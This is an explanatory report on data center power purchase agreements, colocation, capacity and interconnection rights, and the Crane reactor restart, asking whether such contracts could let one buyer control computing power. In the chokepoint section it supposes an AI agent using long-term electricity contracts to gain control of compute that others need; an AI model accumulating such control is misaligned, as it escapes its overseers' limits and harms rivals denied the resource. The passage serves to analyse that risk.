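# Long-term electricity contracts and colocation deals for data centers, and whether they could give one buyer control of computing power

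## How electricity reaches a data center and what a buyer can secure in advance

A long-term electricity contract commits a buyer to a power plant's output, or to a price for that output, often for 15 or 20 years. A colocation deal connects the buyer's building to the plant on the plant's side of its grid connection. The buyers are mostly hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that run very large data centers (buildings full of computer servers). They want the electricity for compute, the installed and powered chips that train and run AI models. Some also pay to restart closed nuclear reactors.

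Chips need electricity to run, so a buyer who reserved enough of it might end up deciding who else can run them. Whether that could happen depends first on what the buyer has bought, because "buying power" can mean several separate things, and a buyer can have one without the others.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of energy flow, like liters per minute from a tap. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of energy that flows at one megawatt for one hour. A data center that draws 500 MW around the clock for a year uses 500 MW × 8,760 hours, or 4.38 million MWh. National statistics use terawatt-hours (TWh), each a million MWh, so the same data center uses 4.38 TWh a year.

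Few data centers run like that. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an analysis from the International Energy Agency (IEA), operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they initially need. The 500 MW in an announcement is therefore usually the maximum a site could draw.

### From the plant to the chips

*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress, divides the grid into three systems. Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to most homes and businesses. Some very large users buy electricity directly from the transmission system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025). A 500 MW data center is one of these very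 large users.

Originally, each utility was a state-regulated monopoly that owned all three systems in its territory. Federal laws of 1978 and 1992 opened generation to competition, and in many parts of the country independent companies now own plants and compete to sell electricity, while utilities keep the wires. In those regions, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale market. The largest is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., an area with more than 65 million people. PJM comes up often in this subject partly because its territory includes northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley".

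Most data centers buy electricity from the local utility as retail customers. Lawson and colleagues describe two other routes. A developer can generate power "behind the meter", so that it never crosses the utility's grid, or sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract with a particular plant.

The power purchase agreement (PPA) is the easiest contract to misread because it does not require a direct cable between the plant and the data center. The plant delivers its electricity to the grid, and the data center draws electricity from the grid in a separate transaction, so the two may be far apart. A company can therefore hold a 20-year PPA with a nuclear plant and still have no power at its own building because the local utility has not connected it.

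### What FERC regulates and what the states regulate

The Federal Power Act divides oversight of electricity between the federal government and the states. The U.S. Code section *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, which opens the act's part on electric utilities, gives what is now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over transmission in interstate commerce and over sales "at wholesale", defined as sales to any person for resale. With some exceptions, the statute excludes generating facilities and local distribution from FERC's authority. States regulate retail sales and most decisions about where to build. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority because its grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states.

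A power plant that sells into PJM's market makes a wholesale sale. If it sells the same electricity directly to a data center that consumes it, the sale is not wholesale because there is no resale, and state law decides whether the plant may make it.

States used to oversee how large customers connected to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had never asserted jurisdiction over retail customers' connections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. Then on June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their tariffs for data centers and other large users. (A tariff is the regulator-approved document that sets a grid operator's or utility's prices and conditions.) In the orders, FERC claims exclusive federal authority over interstate transmission service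 on behalf of large customers, the studies that come before it, and the grid upgrades it requires, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026). States still control the terms of retail sales, who may sell at retail, and where facilities are built.

FERC declined to decide how far its authority extends over other aspects of connecting large customers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). The rules are also still changing. FERC rejected most of PJM's connection plan in October 2026, and PJM had proposed another overhaul by mid-November. Several regulators therefore each review a different part of a large buyer's arrangements.

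### Price, capacity, output and connection

A buyer who wants to be sure of power can secure a price, a capacity commitment, a plant's physical output, or a right to connect to the grid. These options differ greatly in how much they leave for everyone else.

A price agreement takes the least away from rival buyers. In a purely financial agreement, the plant still sells its electricity into the market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. This does not reduce the supply of electricity to the grid, but rivals lose the chance to contract with that plant at that price, which may be a real loss if cheap plants are few.

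Capacity is a plant's commitment to be available when the grid needs it, and the plant sells that commitment separately from its energy. PJM buys capacity for its region at auction. An auction in December 2025 procured 134,479 MW, according to an order from FERC (2026). A plant can commit each megawatt only once, so if 500 MW are used to back a single data center instead, PJM has 500 MW less to call on, or about 0.4% of what it bought. PJM may also have one fewer data center to cover, in which case the net loss to others is small, provided the data center shuts down when its plant does. If the data center relies on the grid for backup instead, other customers are paying for that backup capacity.

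This matters in PJM, which is short of generating capacity, but would hardly matter in a region with plenty of spare plants. In July 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a one-time backstop auction to fill the shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM attributes the shortfall to data center demand, which it thinks could grow by 70 GW by 2038.

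How much electricity a data center leaves for other buyers depends more on its consumption than on its contract. A data center running at 500 MW uses 4.38 million MWh a year whether it has a power purchase agreement, an ordinary utility account or a cable to the plant next door. If it contracts with a plant that would have run anyway, total supply stays the same and less is left for other buyers once the data center switches on. If the contract gets a new plant built, that plant can add about as much electricity as the data center uses. The effect on rivals depends mostly on which of these cases applies, and a headline about a company "buying" a plant's output does not distinguish them.

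Both power plants and electricity users can hold rights to connect to the grid. A plant's interconnection rights allow it to deliver a stated number of megawatts into the grid at a given point. These rights are distinct from the plant's output and can outlive the plant. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved a separate PJM process for transferring them from a closing plant to its replacement. An old plant with a good connection is therefore valuable even if its machinery is worthless.

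A data center needs its own permission to draw power. Lawson and colleagues explain that the existing system has room for new demand during most hours of the year, but utilities plan for the few hours when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If a utility finds that a new customer would endanger supply in those hours, the customer has to wait until the grid is expanded. A customer that agrees to cut its use at those times may get connected sooner. The industry calls this non-firm service, as opposed to firm service, which the grid operator plans for and maintains.

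Suppose the lines into an area can carry another 600 MW at the peak, and one buyer takes 500 MW of it. The next buyer, who needs 300 MW, has to wait for an upgrade that the first buyer didn't need, even if there is plenty of electricity for sale. Since operators often request more than they use at first, part of the 500 MW may sit idle during the wait. How long a buyer may keep unused capacity depends on the connection rules. A connection is therefore the purchase that most directly reduces what is left for the next buyer, but the effect is local, so a full substation in Virginia doesn't delay a rival in Iowa.

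### Why buyers sign years before they need the power

Data centers worldwide consumed 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global demand. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. Its reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh (11.8%), within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The increase from 2024 to the reference case equals the annual consumption of about 104 data centers of 500 MW each, running at full power all year.

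These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. A US total of 649 TWh would be more than two-thirds of what the IEA expects for the whole world, while the same two sources imply that the US share was slightly under half in 2024. Different methods probably explain part of the mismatch. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory base their estimate on shipments of servers and chips and don't account for changes in the availability of grid power, whereas the IEA expects energy and chip bottlenecks to slow near-term growth. Some of the gap may therefore come from chips that companies plan to install but cannot yet power.

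There is reason to discount the higher numbers. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs analysis from May 2026 that expected only 50–60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to come online on time. But demand is also unevenly spread, so national averages understate it in some places. Data centers already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) thinks the share could reach 41–59% by 2030.

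Then there is the difference in building times. A data center can be operational in two to three years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. A new power plant takes longer than that just to get permission to connect. The American Public Power Association, reporting on Berkeley Lab's study of July 2026, gives these figures:

- The median time from a plant's request to a signed interconnection agreement, the contract a plant must have before it connects, was well over three years in 2025. Reaching commercial operation took more than five.
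- Some 2,061 GW of generation and storage were waiting.
- Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn. More than 40% drops out even after signing an interconnection agreement.

The wait may be easing a little. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. All these figures are for power plants. A data center's wait depends on the utility and the site, and Lawson and colleagues say only that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than the data center does.

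A company that starts looking for power when its building is nearly finished is therefore years late. An existing plant is attractive because it already has interconnection rights. A planned plant needs land, permits, equipment, financing and a committed purchaser before it can go ahead, and a hyperscaler can be that purchaser. Time constrains these buyers more than money does. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies above $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026.

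A company with no wish to keep rivals out would sign many of the same contracts, so the contracts alone are poor evidence that a buyer intends to exclude them.

### The chokepoint question

A chokepoint is an input that one party controls and that others can neither do without nor replace in time. Data centers cannot do without electricity, but control and replacement are harder to establish, since a buyer may hold one reactor's output for 20 years while its rivals use other plants, other regions or their own gas turbines. One way to judge "in time" is by the working life of an AI chip, which Smith and colleagues assume is about five years. A rival who waits that long for power misses a chip's whole working life, so even a temporary shortage can matter.

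An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as negotiating, ordering and paying. Suppose an agent is trying to acquire computing power without breaking any law or promise. It also follows side constraints, which are rules that forbid certain kinds of action, such as lying or theft, no matter how much good the action would do. Could it still use long-term electricity contracts to gain control of computing power that others need?

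The tests below go in order because failing an early one usually makes the later ones irrelevant. For example, a contract that only fixes a price does not shut rivals out of anything physical.

1. What did the buyer get: a price, capacity, output or a connection?
2. Can the seller deliver it? A closed reactor has to restart, and a data center has to get its connection, before a contract yields any compute.
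3. How large a share of the relevant supply is it?
4. Does it amount to foreclosure, meaning that it denies rivals an input or a market they need in order to compete?
5. Can the rivals get round it with other power, soon enough to matter?
6. Who could hold such contracts, and could an AI agent be among them?

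## Signing a long-term power purchase agreement

Power purchase agreements for the same number of megawatts can differ greatly. One may pay for equipment that generates new electricity, while another fixes the price of electricity the plant would have sold anyway. Judging how much a contract takes away from other buyers therefore requires knowing its terms. The first term to settle is which output the buyer wants.

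### Existing output or new output

Existing output comes from a plant with a known record and a working grid connection, so a buyer can get it soon. New output may arrive late or over budget, and the buyer may need other power in the meantime. But new output adds to supply, which matters in a region that is running short of power. Utility Dive reported in June 2025 that Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's markets, wants regulators to require new data centers to bring their own power from new sources.

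World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) reports that Google agreed in October 2026 to buy power from both added and existing capacity at Constellation, which owns nuclear plants in several states. Constellation will raise the combined output of 11 reactors by 890 MW under a 20-year PPA. Google will also buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing fleet in PJM under a separate 15-year agreement.

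The 890 MW will come from uprates, which are upgrades to turbines, steam generators and controls that let a working reactor produce more. Constellation expects to finish the first by 2028 and puts its investment at more than $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 million per added megawatt. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, a post for Google, Corio (2026) says all the uprates should be running before the end of 2032 and argues that Google's long-term commitment gives Constellation the certain revenue it needs to invest. That is plausible, although Google's commitment may not be the only reason for the investment. Later in October, Constellation secured a conditional federal loan commitment of up to $5 billion for expanding nuclear output, according to its *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*.

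New output is therefore about a quarter of the 3,590 MW. If Google's data centers in PJM eventually use all 3,590 MW, everyone else will have 2,700 MW less than if Google had built neither the data centers nor the uprates, but 890 MW more than if Google had built the same data centers and signed nothing. The right comparison depends on whether Google would have built the data centers without the contracts, and nobody outside the company can be sure of that.

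Constellation says the 15-year agreement keeps existing plants economically viable without taking anything off the grid. This is a good argument for a plant that would otherwise close, because keeping 1,000 MW running helps other buyers as much as building 1,000 MW. It is somewhat persuasive for Clinton, an Illinois reactor that has relied on a state subsidy. Meta's contract for Clinton starts in June 2027 and supports the plant's operation after that subsidy ends, according to Constellation (2025). The argument is weaker for plants that already make money, as most reactors probably do in a region short of capacity.

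Much of the power nuclear owners are selling is existing output. Constellation announced contracts for 920 MW with its second-quarter results in 2026, and roughly 890 MW of that (unrelated to Google's 890 MW) will come from plants as they stand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. In November, Constellation began offering contracts that pair its existing plants with added batteries, generation and demand response, which means paying customers to cut their use when power is short (Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). How much such a contract adds depends on the size of the batteries and generators, which a single figure for the whole package would not show.

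The table lists other large contracts for plants already running. It leaves out restarts, such as the closed Crane reactor in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. The details of Vistra's contracts come from World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*, and those of the Calvert Cliffs contract come from Walton (2026), *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*.

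| Buyer | Plant | MW | Years | New or existing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | 20, from June 2027 | Existing, except 30 MW | Constellation |
| Meta | Vistra's nuclear plants in PJM | More than 2,600 | 20 | Both | World Nuclear News |
| Amazon | Comanche Peak, Texas | 1,200 | 20, from late 2027, with options for up to 20 more | Existing | World Nuclear News |
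| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Supports a 190 MW expansion | 20 | New; also extends the plant's life | Walton; World Nuclear News |
| Oracle | Point Beach, Wisconsin | A portion of the output | Not announced | Existing | World Nuclear News |
| Google | Loviisa, Finland | Up to 50% of capacity | Long-term; supports operation to 2050 | Existing, with uprates | World Nuclear News |
| Google | Vogtle and Hatch, Georgia | About 96 | Not announced | New | World Nuclear News |

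The figures in the megawatts column are not comparable enough to add up. The Calvert Cliffs figure is the size of an expansion, while the Clinton figure is almost the whole plant. Oracle's commitment still needed approval from Wisconsin's utility regulator when Oracle announced it.

### Physical delivery or financial settlement

A financially settled contract moves only money between the buyer and the plant, according to this formula:

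**Buyer's payment to the plant = (agreed price − market price) × megawatt-hours**

If the result is negative, the plant pays the buyer. Suppose a 500 MW plant runs all year, producing 4.38 million MWh, and the agreed price is $70 per MWh. Suppose also that the buyer's data center uses the same amount of electricity and pays the market price for it.

| | Market price of $40 | Market price of $110 |
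|---|---|---|
| Plant earns from the market | $175.2 million | $481.8 million |
| Settlement | Buyer pays plant $131.4 million | Plant pays buyer $175.2 million |
| Plant keeps | $306.6 million | $306.6 million |
| Buyer pays for its own electricity | $175.2 million | $481.8 million |
| Buyer's total cost | $306.6 million | $306.6 million |

Both sides end up at $70 per MWh whatever the market price is. The plant sold all 4.38 million MWh into the market in both cases, and a rival could have bought any of it at the market price.

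The protection depends on the buyer having a data center that uses a matching amount of electricity. If construction runs a year late and the market price is $40, the buyer owes $131.4 million and has no savings on electricity to offset it. Congested lines can also weaken the protection by making wholesale prices differ from place to place. If electricity costs $40 at the plant but $55 at the data center, the buyer pays $55 for power and another $30 in settlement, a total of $85 instead of the planned $70. The extra $15 adds up to $65.7 million over the year.

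Under physical delivery, the seller supplies the electricity the buyer actually uses. This suits a company that wants one supplier and one bill, but state law has to allow the sale. Amazon's largest announced contract of this kind is with Talen Energy, which owns 90% of Susquehanna, a two-reactor nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen Energy (2025) says that Susquehanna feeds the PJM grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL, delivers the power. Physical delivery can therefore go through the grid. FERC had refused to allow an expansion of an earlier direct connection between the plant and Amazon's data center. Talen needed to inform Pennsylvania's regulator about its new retail business, and its lawyer gave formal notice in November 2025 (Zambito, 2025, *Notice of Material Change*).

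Some contracts also cover environmental attributes, the right to count a plant's carbon-free generation as one's own. Walmart agreed in June 2026 to buy energy, capacity and attributes from the Dresden plant in Illinois, according to Constellation (2026). Meta's contract for the Clinton plant may be much narrower. Constellation calls it an agreement for the plant's output, but the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA* says Meta is buying the attributes and not energy to run its data centers. If the law firm is right, the contract gives Meta no control over electricity, despite the headline figure of 1,121 MW, and rivals lose only the right to claim the plant's clean power.

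### Firm supply or supply only when the plant runs

Reactors stop for refueling and sometimes for faults. Under a contract for supply only when the plant runs, which the industry calls unit-contingent, the buyer has to find other power in those hours. Under a firm contract, the seller has to find it. (This is separate from firm grid service, which concerns the wires and not the seller.)

A unit-contingent contract should be cheaper because it costs the seller less to honor. When the plant stops, the buyer usually still gets power from the grid but loses the agreed price. A 500 MW data center that buys power for 30 days at $110 per MWh instead of $70 pays an extra $14.4 million. The danger is that a reactor trips during a cold snap, when other buyers are also short of power and prices are far above $110.

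Firm supply puts that risk on the seller, who may not be able to carry it. Each of Susquehanna's two reactors produces about 1,240 MW, and Talen's 90% share of one is about 1,110 MW. When Amazon takes the full 1,920 MW and one reactor is down for refueling, Talen is short by about 800 MW. According to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, Talen can fill such gaps from the rest of its fleet, which is mostly gas and oil, although the carbon-free part of the supply has to come from the reactors. A company that owned only Susquehanna would have had to buy the missing power in the market or sell Amazon less.

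### Length

Contracts for new output tend to be long because the plant owner has to recover an investment. Google's agreement, for example, runs 20 years for the uprates and 15 for existing output. A buyer of existing output wants a long contract so that it keeps the power after prices rise or competitors arrive.

The buyer may stop needing the electricity before the contract ends. If an AI chip lasts about five years, a 20-year contract has to suit four generations of chips, and nobody knows what the fourth will look like or where its owner will want to put it. A short contract avoids that problem, but when it ends the buyer has to bid again for the same plant's electricity, perhaps against richer rivals.

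A plant's operating license can also limit the term. Susquehanna's two licenses run to 2042 and 2044, and the regulator can extend them by up to 20 years, according to Talen Energy's *Prospectus Supplement No. 7* (2025). Talen's contract with Amazon runs through 2042, outlasting a federal tax credit for nuclear power that ends in 2032.

A contract's start date matters as much as its length but gets less attention. The contracts Constellation reported in its second quarter begin between 2029 and 2032. Until then, the plants sell to other customers, so the contracts don't reduce the supply available to a rival that needs electricity in 2027. But rivals can no longer get a long contract for that output, which may immediately hurt one that needs such a contract to raise money for a data center.

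### Price and indexation

The parties can fix one price for the whole term, raise it by a set percentage each year, or tie it to inflation or to the market. A fixed price makes the contract easiest to borrow against, but if costs rise faster than expected, the seller will want to get out of it, which is bad for the buyer too. Tying the price to inflation protects the seller but makes the buyer's costs harder to predict. Tying it to the market gives the buyer little protection against changes in market prices.

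The price in Amazon's contract with Talen rises by a fixed 2% a year from 2028, which makes it about 35% higher in 2042 than in 2027. Under an earlier contract between them, from 2024, Amazon's commitment grew in steps of 120 MW, and each step had its own fixed price for an initial 10 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*.

Neither company has announced a price per megawatt-hour for the 2025 contract, but one can be estimated. Talen's release confirms that the contract runs through 2042 and covers 1,920 MW at full quantity, but it gives no dollar value. The widely repeated figure of $18 billion is the revenue Talen expects over the life of the contract at full quantity. It comes from Talen's presentation to investors, according to Utility Dive.

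The quick calculation is to assume 1,920 MW around the clock for 17 years:

1,920 MW × 8,760 hours × 17 years = 286 million MWh

$18 billion ÷ 286 million MWh = $63 per MWh

This figure is too low because Amazon doesn't take 1,920 MW from the first day. The same money therefore buys fewer megawatt-hours, at a higher price for each. The contract allows for 840 to 1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW in 2032. The build-up cases below assume that deliveries start at zero in 2025, grow in equal yearly steps between the stated dates, and stay at 1,920 MW from 2032 through 2042.

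| Assumed deliveries | Energy by the end of 2042 | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,920 MW throughout | 286 million MWh | $63 per MWh |
| 1,200 MW in 2029, then 1,920 MW in 2032 | 239 million MWh | $75 per MWh |
| 840 MW in 2029, then 1,920 MW in 2032 | 228 million MWh | $79 per MWh |

An even slower case, in which Amazon stops at 1,680 MW, would give $89, but that number is misleading because Talen would then earn less than $18 billion. The estimates also assume that Amazon draws its full allowance every hour. If it drew 90% on average and paid only for what it used, the $75 estimate would rise to about $84.

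These are averages over the whole term, but the price rises every year. In the faster of the two build-up cases, it would start at about $64 per MWh, reach $70 in 2032 and end at $86. Talen also told investors that the contract would bring in up to $1.4 billion a year at full volume. Dividing that by 16.8 million MWh gives $83 per MWh, well above the $70 estimated for 2032. The two figures are consistent if $1.4 billion is the revenue of a late year, around 2040. If Talen meant 2032, either early deliveries are much cheaper or smaller than assumed here, or the $18 billion leaves something out. Amazon probably pays between $65 and $85 per MWh, depending on the year.

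Talen produced electricity at Susquehanna for less than $24 per MWh in 2024, all costs included. Amazon is therefore paying roughly three times the cost of production, though Talen could have sold to others at a profit too. Amazon's price includes capacity and the carbon-free claim as well as energy, so it isn't comparable with a wholesale energy price. Amazon also pays for transmission and distribution in addition to that price.

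Rivals can use the estimate as a threshold. If a company can buy power elsewhere for $90 per megawatt-hour, and its chips earn far more than that from each megawatt-hour, it loses little beyond a good price when Amazon takes Susquehanna's power.

### Minimum purchase

A seller that sets aside output for a growing customer wants assurance that the customer will grow. The strictest solution is take-or-pay, in which the buyer pays the full price for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses any. Amazon's contract with Talen is milder, with a minimum that rises each year until 2032. If Amazon falls short, it pays Talen the difference between the contract price and the market price, up to a cap.

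Suppose Amazon falls 300 MW short of its commitment for a year, or 2.63 million MWh, when the contract price is $75 per MWh and the market price is $50. Under this formula it would owe about $66 million, compared with $197 million under strict take-or-pay. If the market price were $75 or higher, Amazon would owe nothing, because Talen could sell the power to someone else without a loss.

This arrangement makes it cheap to reserve a reactor's output and not use it. But the payment assumes that Talen sells the unused electricity in the market, where a rival can buy it. Amazon would have to consume the electricity to keep it from competitors. Reserving it without using it would only deny them a long-term contract with that plant.

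A high minimum can ruin a buyer whose data centers open late, but if the minimum or the cap on the payment is low, banks may not lend against the seller's revenue.

### Collateral

Each side of a 17-year contract has to trust the other to honor it until the end. If Amazon's contract ended early and the market price was $20 per megawatt-hour below the contract price, Talen would lose about $336 million a year at full volume, or $3.4 billion over ten years before discounting. Amazon would lose the same amount if Talen failed when the market price was $20 above the contract price.

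A party puts up collateral against such a loss. The collateral can be a parent company's guarantee, a bank's promise to pay, or cash. A hyperscaler may need only a parent's guarantee, which costs it almost nothing. When Vistra announced the sale of Comanche Peak's output, it could not yet name Amazon as the buyer, but it told investors that the customer was large and had an investment-grade credit rating. To buy from the same plant at the same price, a new company with no rating would probably have to deposit cash or pay a bank for a guarantee.

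Some contracts require a party to post more collateral when the market moves against it. A company can run out of cash meeting these demands, even if the contract would have made money in the end. Fixed collateral avoids this but leaves the other side exposed after a large market move.

### Resale, assignment and change of control

A buyer with more power than it needs will want to pass some on. Amazon can move its purchases among its sites anywhere in Pennsylvania, which protects it if one campus is delayed. Selling the electricity to another company is harder, because Amazon would have to meet FERC's rules for wholesale sellers or the state's rules for retail sellers. It is more practical for a hyperscaler to use surplus power to run servers and rent those out.

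Assignment means transferring the contract itself to someone else. Sellers generally want the right to refuse, since they agreed to rely on one company's credit and might end up relying on another's. Buyers want at least the freedom to assign the contract to their own subsidiaries and lenders. If the clause is too strict, a buyer in trouble can't transfer the contract to a stronger company that is willing to take it.

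Control of a contract can also change without an assignment. If one company buys another that holds PPAs, the contracts stay with the same legal entity, but that entity has a new parent. A change-of-control clause lets the other party object, ask for more collateral or end the contract when this happens. Without such clauses, one buyer could gain control of many contracts by acquiring the companies that hold them, without any plant owner's consent. Talen's release about the Amazon contract does not mention collateral, assignment or change of control.

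### Options on future output

An option to extend gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to keep buying power after the first term ends. Amazon's contract for Comanche Peak can run for up to 20 years beyond its first 20, and its contract with Talen also includes options to extend. The value of an option depends on the price of power during the extension. An option with a price fixed today could be very valuable in 2042, but one at the market price at that time only gives the buyer priority over other buyers. If the regulator doesn't renew a reactor's license, the reactor will have no output to sell during an extension.

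An option can also let the buyer take less power. Amazon had the right to stop at 480 MW at the Susquehanna campus, but gave it up in the 2025 agreement. Such an option protects the buyer if it needs less power than planned. The seller has to hold back output that the buyer may never want, and may well ask for a higher price in return.

Many announcements also include plans that give the buyer no contractual option. Talen and Amazon agreed to explore small modular reactors, but Talen's chief executive, Mac McFarland, said this involved no capital commitment and that such reactors were 11 to 15 years away. Google and Constellation have a framework for evaluating new generation, storage and demand response. As the companies describe them, neither arrangement gives the buyer any electricity or stops the seller from talking to others.

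A plant owner who grants a true option on a future long-term contract can't promise the same years to a rival buyer. Unlike a minimum-purchase clause, the option can reserve those years before the buyer has agreed to take any power.

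## Restarting a closed reactor for one buyer

A closed reactor has no electricity to sell, so a buyer who wants its output has to commit years in advance. Microsoft made such a commitment in September 2024 for Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center. Unit 2, on the same site, partly melted down in 1979. Unit 1 closed in 2019 because it could not compete on price.

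### What Microsoft agreed to buy

Constellation (2024) announced a 20-year power purchase agreement with Microsoft, which would use the reactor's output to help match its data centers' consumption in PJM with carbon-free energy. Microsoft is buying all of the reactor's energy, capacity and clean-energy attributes, according to Utility Dive. Neither company has published the price, but the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls it a premium.

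The reactor will feed all its output into the grid, so Microsoft's servers can run on electricity from other plants if the restart is late. But Microsoft won't get the agreed price or be able to make the clean-energy claim during the delay.

Most of the plant is already in place, and Constellation estimates that restarting it will cost about $1.6 billion. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is lending the company $1 billion. For 835 MW, the restart would cost about $1.9 million per megawatt, less than half of what Constellation expects to pay per megawatt for the uprates in its deal with Google.

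The low cost depends on the reactor running for a long time. Constellation has so far asked to run it only until April 19, 2034, when its old operating license would have expired. If the 20-year contract begins when the reactor restarts in 2027, it will last until 2047. At full power the reactor produces about 7.3 million MWh a year, so the $1.6 billion comes to $11 per MWh over 20 years, before interest. If the reactor had to stop in 2034, it would be about $34. Microsoft has signed up for many years of output that no license yet covers, though Constellation plans to seek an extension to 2054.

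### The steps to a restart

Once a reactor's owner certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it has permanently stopped operating the reactor and removed the fuel, the license no longer allows it to load fuel or run the reactor. To restart, the owner needs an exemption from that rule and amendments that restore the license's old operating requirements. It also has to repair the equipment, rehire and train staff, and reconnect to the grid.

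Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that this is a lot to keep track of but relatively straightforward. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, is more worried. He thinks owners could make the old plants safe if they spent enough, but that they aren't doing so. He also points out that the plants were designed for the weather of an earlier era.

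The table shows Crane's progress as of early December 2026. The main sources are World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) for licensing and Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026) for the expected approval date and grid schedule.

| Step | Status at Crane |
|---|---|
| Inspection, repair and staffing | In progress. Constellation said in September that the restart was ahead of schedule. |
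| Environmental review | Complete. In September, the NRC found no significant impact. |
| Exemption and three license amendments | Submitted. In March, Constellation expected approval in early 2027. |
| Fuel loading | Has to wait for the NRC's approval. |
| Grid connection | PJM's last study was due to finish on December 28, with a final agreement by late February 2027. |

Constellation first planned to restart the reactor in 2028 and now aims for the second half of 2027. Nothing in the table looks likely to stop the restart, but the NRC and PJM have not yet given the two most important approvals.

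### The power lines that Crane was waiting for

The biggest threat to the schedule was connecting Crane to the grid. In October 2025, PJM told Constellation that, according to its first study of the connection, ten parts of the transmission system would overload with Crane and the other proposed plants running. Seven were 500-kilovolt (kV) facilities and three were 230 kV facilities.

PJM had already planned projects that would fix many of these overloads. PJM's *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2026) reports that 70 upgrades had to be finished before Crane could be "fully deliverable", with a lasting right to send its full output into the grid. They included hundreds of miles of new lines as far away as southern Virginia and West Virginia, and some were not due until December 31, 2030. More than half were already behind schedule, 21 of them by three years or more.

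Crane could run before then, but it could sell only as much power as PJM's yearly study found the grid could take. If PJM had allowed only 400 MW in a given year, Constellation would have been unable to deliver the other 435 MW, even with a working reactor and a buyer for all of its output.

Constellation argued that this is particularly hard on a nuclear plant. The owner has to order fuel and schedule refueling long in advance, and it can't lay off and rehire hundreds of specialists according to each year's result. Running a reactor below full power for long periods can also increase vibration and wear. Constellation had an obvious interest in stressing these problems, but they are plausible.

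Money could solve only part of the problem. Constellation agreed to spend roughly $100 million to rebuild a 230 kV line near the plant, but neither it nor Microsoft could build transmission lines across several states by 2027.

### Moving Eddystone's rights to Crane

Constellation's solution was to use the interconnection rights of Eddystone, a power station it owns near Philadelphia, about 100 miles from Crane. Eddystone's Units 3 and 4 are roughly 50 years old and burn oil and gas. Constellation had planned to close them on May 31, 2025, but the day before, DOE ordered it to keep them available because of a shortage of generation in PJM.

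Under DOE's orders, however, the two units did not count as capacity. They could produce energy when PJM needed it, but their 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights, which a plant needs to sell capacity in PJM, were going unused.

Transferring rights between distant plants can work because electricity from a plant spreads over many lines. In a simplified example from Constellation engineer Yonas Habtemichael, an old plant and a new plant each add 400 MW to Line A. The new plant also adds 400 MW to Line C, which the old plant doesn't use. If the new plant takes over the old plant's rights, PJM no longer holds it responsible for an overload on Line A, because the line carries no more than PJM had already allowed for. PJM still holds it responsible for an overload on Line C.

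A transfer of 760 MW therefore doesn't guarantee that Crane can deliver 760 MW, because it removes only the obstacles that the two plants share. Habtemichael expected the transfer, together with updates to PJM's model, to clear all seven 500 kV overloads and to let Crane proceed without waiting for at least 30 of the planned upgrades. Of the three 230 kV overloads, the $100 million rebuild would fix one and a project due in June 2027 would fix another. Constellation was still looking for a solution to the third.

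PJM's tariff did not allow Constellation to make this change at that stage of the connection process. If Constellation withdrew and reapplied, Crane would not get a connection agreement before 2028. In March 2026, Constellation therefore asked FERC to waive both this rule and a requirement that PJM's market monitor review the loss of Eddystone's capacity status.

FERC grants such waivers if the applicant acted in good faith, the waiver is limited, it solves a concrete problem, and it does not harm others. The market monitor argued that Constellation's request did not meet these criteria, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026). PJM did not oppose the request, but it had not checked Constellation's modeling and asked FERC to limit any waiver to the facts of this case.

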